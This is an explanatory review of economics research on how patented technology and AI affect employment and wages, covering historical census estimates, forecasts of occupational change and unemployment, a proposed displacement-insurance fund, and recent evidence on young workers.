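Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, applied the same model to a much longer period, using patents and census counts of employment. The oldest edition of the Dictionary of Occupational Titles dates from 1939, so they had a version of GPT-4o with web search list the tasks of every census occupation in each decade from 1850 to 2010. It produced about 84,000 entries, or roughly 14 per occupation in each decade. A task's exposure is the share of patents over the next 10 or 20 years that closely match it. They had no historical scores for the importance of each task, so they gave every task in a list equal weight.

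Where official descriptions exist, the model's lists resemble those for the same occupation and period. Lists for earlier periods are harder to check, and some may reflect modern knowledge. For firemen in 1940, the model's listed sources include a 1940 report from the city of Dayton, but also Wikipedia and a job-listings website. In the discussion printed with the paper, the economist Katharine Abraham suggested telling the model to ignore the official descriptions and checking whether it still produced similar lists. Papanikolaou replied that the model didn't always follow instructions and that the team couldn't be certain which sources it used.

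A one-standard-deviation increase in mean exposure was associated with 11–13 percentage points less employment growth over a decade, while a one-standard-deviation increase in concentration was associated with 6–7 points more. Estimates using a shift-share instrument built from earlier breakthrough patents were similar. There was no clear effect between 1880 and 1920, when census definitions of occupations were changing and immigration was high, so the analysis focuses on the years after 1910.

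The estimates shrank when the authors adjusted for occupations' shares of manual and cognitive tasks. The ten-year loss from mean exposure fell from about 13 points to 7, and the gain from concentration fell from about 6 points to 4. Over 20 years, the loss fell from 21 points to 6 and was no longer clearly different from zero. The authors describe the drop in the mean-exposure effect as modest, but these figures suggest that part of the original effect reflected a general decline in manual work.

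### Which jobs grew and which shrank

The effect of technology on cognitive work reversed during the century. Schmidt and colleagues used a language model to sort tasks into manual, cognitive and interpersonal types, then examined how each type's exposure to technology was related to employment over the following decade.

| Type of task exposed | 1910–1970 | 1960–2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | Employment fell | Employment fell |
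| Cognitive | Employment grew | Employment fell |
| Interpersonal | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Calculating machines and other early inventions seem to have helped people do cognitive work, while computers took over some of it. The evidence for this change is weaker over 20-year periods, where the results for cognitive tasks mostly lose statistical significance once the analysis includes concentration. The result for interpersonal tasks is also imprecise, because few patents match those tasks, but it agrees with the earnings records, in which people whose jobs depended on dealing with others lost almost no earnings.

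The authors also calculated how much of the difference in growth between broad groups of occupations their technology measures could account for. Over 1910–2020, in percentage points per year:

| Comparison | Actual gap in growth | Gap predicted from technology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Occupations with the most educated workers vs the least educated | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Occupations with the most women vs the fewest | 1.6 | 0.8 |
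| Low-skill services vs middle-skill manual jobs | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| High-skill jobs vs middle-skill manual jobs | 2.1 | 0.9 |

The first two rows compare the top and bottom fifths of employment. On average, technology accounts for about half of the faster growth of female-intensive occupations, mainly because it replaced production work and favored services. The predicted share varied widely between periods. It was about 30% in both 1910–1960 and 1950–1990, but 145% in 1980–2020, when the predicted gap was larger than the actual one. The paper also estimates the effects separately for each decade from the same data it explains, which makes a good fit easier to achieve.

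Schmidt and colleagues studied age differences by comparing the number of people of a given age in an occupation with the number from the same generation in that occupation ten years later. A one-standard-deviation increase in mean exposure reduced employment growth by 11.4 points among people aged 46–65 and by 6.7 points among those aged 26–45. Among those aged 16–25, the estimate was 2.4 points and not clearly different from zero. The number of new young entrants fell by 9 points relative to less exposed occupations.

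The larger losses among older workers fit with vintage-specific human capital, though some of these workers may have retired early. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a different pattern for generative AI, where experienced workers show no gap comparable to that of young workers. Schmidt and colleagues also conclude that concentration helps younger workers most. Their 10-year estimates support this, but over 20 years the youngest and oldest groups gain equally.

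### Did workers change tasks, or did their main task survive?

In a comment printed with the paper, the economist Christina Patterson doubts that the concentration result shows workers moving to other tasks. Employment may fall less when a technology does not affect the core of a job. Concentrated exposure would then be associated with smaller employment losses even if no workers changed tasks.

Her example is the telephone operator of the 1920s. When she asked a language model for the job's tasks, it listed twelve, including plugging in cords, watching lights and ringing subscribers. She regards many of these as parts of one task, connecting and managing calls. The automatic exchange would match many of the twelve, so the job's exposure would look spread across many tasks, although the exchange eliminated a single core task. Exposure would look concentrated mainly when a technology affected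 a peripheral task.

Importance weights would help separate the two cases. Suppose one of a job's four tasks has an exposure of 0.8 to a technology, while the other three have no exposure and share the remaining weight equally.

| Weight of the exposed task | Mean exposure | Exposure concentration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% (equal weights) | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 80% (a core task) | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 5% (a peripheral task) | 0.04 | 0.03 |

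With equal weights, the historical study would record the first row in every case. Patterson suggested asking a language model for the weights. When she tried this for operators, the model assigned about 80% of the job to connecting and monitoring calls.

Papanikolaou and Schmidt replied that language models are still poor at producing such numbers. Schmidt added that the lists may already reflect each task's weight, because important tasks tend to take up more entries. This would work if the proportions were right. A task that makes up 80% of a job and fills 80% of the list has the same effect on both measures as a task with an 80% weight. But the check on the lists compared their average meaning with that of official descriptions, which is weak evidence that the proportions are right.

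Papanikolaou also said that the team had found similar results with O*NET weights, citing the AI study. This only partly answers Patterson. O*NET scores run from 1 to 5, so in a list of twelve tasks no single entry can have more than 5/16, or 31%, of the total weight. A core task can get 80% only if the list splits it into several entries. The weights make it more likely that technology aimed at the core of a job raises mean exposure, and concentration still has a positive effect after Hampole and colleagues account for the mean.

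The job postings are better evidence that work shifts between tasks, since mentions of skills tied to exposed tasks decline within the same occupation and firm, but they don't establish that this shift saves jobs. Even when workers in the model can't shift their effort at all, the concentration effect is positive because of how pay is calculated. Patterson thinks both explanations probably hold to some extent. If workers can adapt, a job may survive AI automating its core task, but it may not if jobs last only because their core is untouched.

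### Whether growth in an industry helps the workers it exposes

Patterson's other objection concerns industry spillovers, the hiring that follows when new technology makes an industry more productive. Schmidt and colleagues measured these spillovers by the growth in patents relevant to each industry. When that growth was one standard deviation higher, employment grew 8–11 points more over a decade across all the industry's occupations.

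In telephony, those patents would include the automatic exchange, long-distance repeaters, better cables and more attractive desk telephones. The last three expanded the market whether or not a machine connected the calls. Patterson therefore takes the result to mean that innovative industries hire more, not that labor-saving technology creates enough growth to offset the job losses it causes.

The calculation also gives every occupation in an industry the same boost. Repeaters may have increased demand for technicians, but they did little to increase demand for local operators whose work was now done by a switch. Patterson suspects that this averaging hides some of the divergence between occupations, so technology may have polarized employment more than the authors estimate. Papanikolaou accepted that the model misses such differences and said the team was exploring one in which some occupations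 supply inputs to others.

The AI study is less open to the first criticism because it measures each firm's own use of AI instead of all the patents in its industry. The second criticism still applies, because the study assumes that a growing firm's extra hiring raises demand equally for the people AI can replace and for everyone else.

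## Forecasts of AI's effect on employment and pay

Seegmiller has co-written two forecasts of AI's effects on work. One projects which occupations will grow or shrink over the next decade, and the other projects unemployment over about 20 years. Both come from models, so the results depend heavily on assumptions about AI's abilities and costs.

### Which occupations gain ground

Schmidt and colleagues end their study of two centuries of patents with a projection for AI. They use the same model of mean exposure and concentration, but because the patents of the next ten years don't exist yet, they have to assume which tasks AI will do.

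In their baseline, AI can do any cognitive task that takes less than a year to learn. Tasks that take one to five years to learn count as half exposed. Tasks that take longer don't count, nor do manual or interpersonal tasks. That leaves about a third of all tasks exposed. The price of AI falls by 14% a year, as the price of computer hardware did between 1984 and 2015, or by 78% over the decade. Industries with many new AI patents also get extra demand from new products.

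The forecast sets ν, which measures how easily technology can replace people within a task, at 4.63, the value implied by the historical link between patents and employment. Kogan and colleagues had estimated only 1.70 for routine tasks. Much of the historical link comes from machines taking over manual work, so the forecast assumes that AI will affect simple cognitive work the way mechanization affected manual work.

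The table shows the projected gap in annual growth of labor demand, in percentage points. The second column replaces the authors' assumption about tasks with the exposure scores from "GPTs are GPTs".

| Comparison | Baseline | Alternative scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Occupations with the most educated workers vs the least educated | −0.65 | −1.21 |
| Occupations with the most women vs the fewest | −0.53 | −0.56 |
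| Managers vs middle-skill jobs | −0.59 | −1.05 |
| Sales and professional jobs vs middle-skill jobs | −0.29 | −0.82 |
| Clerical and technical jobs vs middle-skill jobs | −0.85 | −1.12 |

This would undo part of the twentieth-century pattern, in which technology added about 1.1 points a year to the growth of the most educated occupations relative to the least educated. Occupations with average levels of education would do worst.

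These figures measure differences in growth between occupations, so they don't show whether jobs will be lost overall. A gap of −0.65 percentage points could mean that the least educated occupations grow by 1% a year and the most educated by 0.35%, or that they shrink by 2% and 2.65%. As in the historical estimates, anything that affects all occupations equally cancels out. In the discussion printed with the paper, the economist Adrien Auclert suggested adding assumptions about labor supply to estimate the total effect.

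Another economist, Michèle Tertilt, was surprised by the result for women, since the work of teachers, nurses and childcare workers seems hard to automate. She wondered whether the model gives too much weight to the few hours they spend on tasks AI could do. Papanikolaou replied that the result comes from the large number of women in clerical and administrative jobs.

The paper lists several omissions from its model. One is new tasks, which have been a large source of jobs in the past. There are some signs that AI is already creating them. Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog, quotes figures in which 11% of firms using AI say it introduced a task no one had been doing, and 10% say it performed a task an employee used to do. The projected shift toward lower-paid work also covers only wages, so inequality at the top could still rise if few households own the companies that profit from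 AI.

William Kerr, an economist who wrote a comment on the paper, accepts its projection for AI that does only cognitive work but doubts it when robots are included. Companies are investing heavily in machines that use AI to act in the physical world, and Kerr says that with these machines "all bets are off" about which jobs face the greatest threat. For example, self-driving vehicles, if they spread, would hurt drivers, who are lower-paid and mostly male and whom the forecast expects to gain relative to other workers.

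Kerr also doubts that anyone can predict a technology's effects from a list of tasks. In the mid-2000s, well-informed observers might have guessed that smartphones would handle payments and navigation, but few would have predicted that ride-hailing would be the phones' largest effect on work.

The baseline assumes that AI can't do work that takes years to learn, which already looks too cautious. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark of economically valuable tasks in which AI systems matched or beat industry professionals nearly half the time. If AI can do such work, demand would probably shift further away from educated workers than in the baseline.

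### Pay at firms that adopted AI

The second forecast starts from tax records. *Labor, Despite AI* (Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, 2026) links a Census Bureau survey of businesses to their workers' earnings. Seegmiller is one of its six authors, who presented the work in slides dated July 2026.

They study about 900 firms that adopted AI in 2021 or 2022. Within each firm, they compare workers in highly exposed occupations (the top 10%) with their colleagues:

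wage growth = worker effect + firm-year effect + β × high exposure

The firm-year effect removes anything that changed pay across the whole firm that year. The exposure scores come from the résumé study by Hampole and colleagues. Some scores for individual occupations look odd, such as farmers ranking third and insurance underwriters scoring zero.

After employers adopted AI, wages grew 2–3% more for highly exposed workers than for their colleagues. The exposed workers were no more likely to suffer a sharp fall in earnings, though they changed jobs slightly more often. The gains were larger in occupations, such as aerospace and electrical engineering, where AI-using employers tend to do their own AI research.

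At firms that shrank after adopting AI, exposed workers' wage growth relative to their colleagues was 5.7–7.3 log points (roughly 6–7%) lower after two years than at firms with stable employment. Firms that shrank seem to be a minority. In the survey, 83% of adopters said AI had not changed the size of their workforce, 11% said it had grown and 6% said it had shrunk.

The average gain is less certain than the loss. A national boom in demand for economists and analysts in 2021 would also have raised exposed workers' pay, and Chequer and colleagues can adjust for such booms only when they compare shrinking firms with others. Most of these firms adopted AI before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The researchers acknowledge that the survey may miss the effects of modern chatbots, and they plan to repeat the analysis with firms that adopted them.

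### A model in which AI learns from workers

In their model, each worker has some skills that AI can learn, h(a), and others that it can't, h(n). While someone does a job, the firm gathers data, *d*, on the part that AI can learn, and it can also buy data from outside. Each quarter, the firm chooses one of three ways to produce.

| Choice | Output |
| --- | --- |
| No automation | [(s × h(n))^ρ + ((1 − s) × h(a))^ρ]^(1/ρ) |
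| Partial automation: the worker stays | (1 − κ) × [h(n)^ρ + d^ρ]^(1/ρ) |
| Full automation: the firm fires the worker | (1 − κ) × d |

Here *s* is the job's weight on the skill AI can't learn, and κ is the share of output used to run the AI. Under partial automation, the worker can concentrate entirely on h(n). ρ measures how well data can substitute for a person's remaining skill. At ρ = 1 the two are perfect substitutes, and their contributions add up.

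The authors estimate ρ at 0.484 and κ at 0.462. Suppose both of a worker's skills equal 1 and the firm has a full set of data, so *d* is also 1.

| | ρ = 0.484 | ρ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No automation | 2.09 | 1.00 |
| Partial automation | 2.25 | 1.08 |
| Full automation | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Keeping the worker adds 1.71 to what the data can produce alone with the estimated ρ, but only 0.54 with perfect substitutes. If only a single quarter mattered, the firm would keep a worker who took up to 76% of the output in the first case and up to 50% in the second. Firing the worker also stops the firm from learning, so its data eventually go out of date.

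Chequer and colleagues call this strong complementarity between labor and data. However, the elasticity of substitution is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.484), or about 1.9, and economists normally call two inputs substitutes when it is above 1. The model does imply that better data make the worker's remaining skill more productive.

Much of the argument depends on the assumption that AI must learn from workers. As support, the slides cite research in which AI models got worse when trained repeatedly on their own output, but that finding is narrower than the assumption. DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without human games to copy. A computer can also check whether code passes its tests, so AI can learn some office work by trial and error. Data from workers should matter more where success depends on a client's reaction or a company's own procedures.

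Among surveyed firms that tested AI in 2016–2018, 9% named lack of access to data as an obstacle and 8% named unreliable data, compared with 24% that named cost. Large firms named data problems much more often, so weighting firms by employment raises the two data figures to 21% and 36%.

### Unemployment in each scenario

The paper then calculates where the economy would settle if AI improved until 2042. "Exposure" in the table is the share of new workers' skills that AI can learn, which rises ninefold to 75%.

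| Scenario | Unemployment | Retraining rate | Change in wages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 4.5% | 17% | – |
| Cost of running AI falls 90% | 4.4% | 4% | +47% |
| Exposure rises ninefold | 6.3% | 69% | +10% |
| Both of these changes | 5.0% | 57% | +59% |
| Data go out of date 90% more slowly | 6.2% | 34% | −2% |
| AI becomes a perfect substitute | 5.6% | 33% | +89% |
| Perfect substitute and ninefold exposure | 14.8% | 62% | +93% |

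Cheaper AI barely affects unemployment in the model, because firms mostly use it alongside workers. The slides describe the 90% fall in cost as an extension of the 4% annual decline that the authors infer for 2022 to 2026. But a 4% annual decline over 20 years would lower the cost by only 56%. A 90% fall would take a decline of about 11% a year, which is faster than the recent trend.

The slides' main result is that even extreme changes leave long-run unemployment below 6.5%, but this holds only while ρ stays near its estimated value, as the last row shows. The estimate of ρ comes mainly from a wage gap of 2.0 log points in the year that firms adopted AI, so a prediction for the 2040s depends on a small difference in pay from before chatbots spread. If a boom in certain occupations explains part of that gap, the model overstates how much firms need their workers.

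Retraining matters almost as much. When exposure rises ninefold, the retraining rate has to quadruple from its baseline to keep unemployment at 6.3%. Workers in the model don't age, so someone near retirement can retrain as readily as a new graduate. This assumption fits poorly with the census records, which show larger losses for older workers.

The wage figures are harder to interpret. In the model's formula, perfect substitution lowers the combined output of a given worker and set of data, so the 89% wage rise must come from something else, such as retraining or a change in who still has a job. The model also fails to match some of the facts it was meant to match. It predicts that 1.8% of workers were at firms that adopted AI and cut jobs in 2023, compared with 0.4% in the survey, so it is too pessimistic on this measure.

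### An insurance fund for displaced workers

Workers can't buy insurance against losing their jobs to AI. Chequer and colleagues propose a public fund to provide it, paid for by a tax on company profits and data sales. The best tax rate in their model is 0.74%.

The fund would make a one-time payment of about $120,000 to an unemployed worker whose job a firm had fully automated. Proving that AI was the reason might be difficult, so the estimate of the fund's value is based on only one in ten of these workers getting the money. To someone who doesn't yet know what skills they will have, the fund would be worth as much as a permanent 0.7% increase in consumption. A tax of 0.1% would deliver more than half of that benefit.

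In this version of the model, the fund produces larger gains than ordinary unemployment insurance because it pays only people displaced by automation. But the model's workers spend everything they earn and have no savings, which makes any insurance more valuable. The case for the fund would be weaker for people who could draw on savings.

### Young workers since ChatGPT

Schmidt and colleagues expect AI to harm younger workers less than older ones because young people can learn new skills more easily and have more reason to do so, but recent payroll data suggest the opposite.

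Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a 19% employment gap for workers aged 22–25. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in this age group fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). In July 2025 the gap was 15%.

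The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. In the census records, too, fewer young people entered occupations highly exposed to new technology. Historically, being young was an advantage for people already in the job. Only older workers don't fit the historical pattern, because no such gap has opened for them so far.

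One explanation is that the forecast's model treats everyone in an occupation alike. If AI takes over tasks that need little experience, it should threaten beginners most, because they do more of those tasks, but the model can't show this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues similarly suggest that AI may replace knowledge people learn from books and courses, while making knowledge gained through practice more valuable.

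Employment of young workers fell by 18 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed. The gap is 9 points after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation. This adjustment may remove the effects of pandemic disruption to education, but it may also remove part of AI's effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that graduates have. How much of the gap is due to AI remains uncertain, and the authors call their results descriptive.

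Brookings cites research by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, who found that job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and link the decline to rising interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also see an earlier decline, but in their data it only reversed a pandemic boom. Exposed occupations were back to about their 2018–2019 position by November 2022, then kept falling for more than three years. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates does not change the 18-point estimate.

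Another doubt is that the payroll sample overrepresents large firms. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in the payroll data, but 2 points and not clearly different from zero in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey.

Young people's employment fell in occupations where users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude mostly hand tasks over to it, but didn't fall in the same way where they mostly use it to help them work. This is the best evidence that AI contributed to the fall, because interest rates wouldn't obviously produce that difference.

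Other research from 2026 is consistent with a limited effect. In *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas study, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) also link AI exposure to falling employment only among younger workers, and infer just a slight effect on total unemployment. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that some companies seem to have laid people off to free up cash for AI investment or to reverse pandemic over-hiring.

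Evidence from individual companies looks more positive. According to Noahpinion, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) find that firms tend to hire, even for entry-level jobs, when they adopt more AI. Young workers could still be worse off overall. Growing firms may be quicker to adopt AI, and they may take business from competitors that then hire less.

### Seegmiller's own statements about AI

In February 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, Seegmiller gave his own view in a Kellogg Insight newsletter, *The jobs at risk from ChatGPT*. He thought the people most at risk were those who retrieve or analyze a lot of information without using much judgment, including some data analysts. He thought people would still have a role where data are scarce, rules change or the work calls for creativity, and he expected people skills to become more valuable. He also warned that older workers, and workers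 highly skilled at tasks AI takes over, would find it hard to adapt.

His list of AI's weaknesses described the systems of early 2023 and soon became outdated. Scores on software engineering benchmarks rose from 4.4% to 71.7% between 2023 and 2024, according to figures that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite.

By June 2025, Seegmiller was putting more emphasis on how jobs adjust. He told Kellogg Insight that AI was "the next big thing" and would change the job market for perhaps twenty years. He said he had used AI to code an economic model, which would normally have taken him several hours, and spent the time on writing and working out how to explain his research. His joint work with Hampole, Papanikolaou and Schmidt describes this kind of shift between tasks, though professors have more freedom than most people to choose what to work on next.

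He also expected language models to automate more legal work, because it involves reading so much text. Legal occupations had fared relatively well in the joint study of earlier AI. He advised working "in conjunction with AI rather than in competition with AI."
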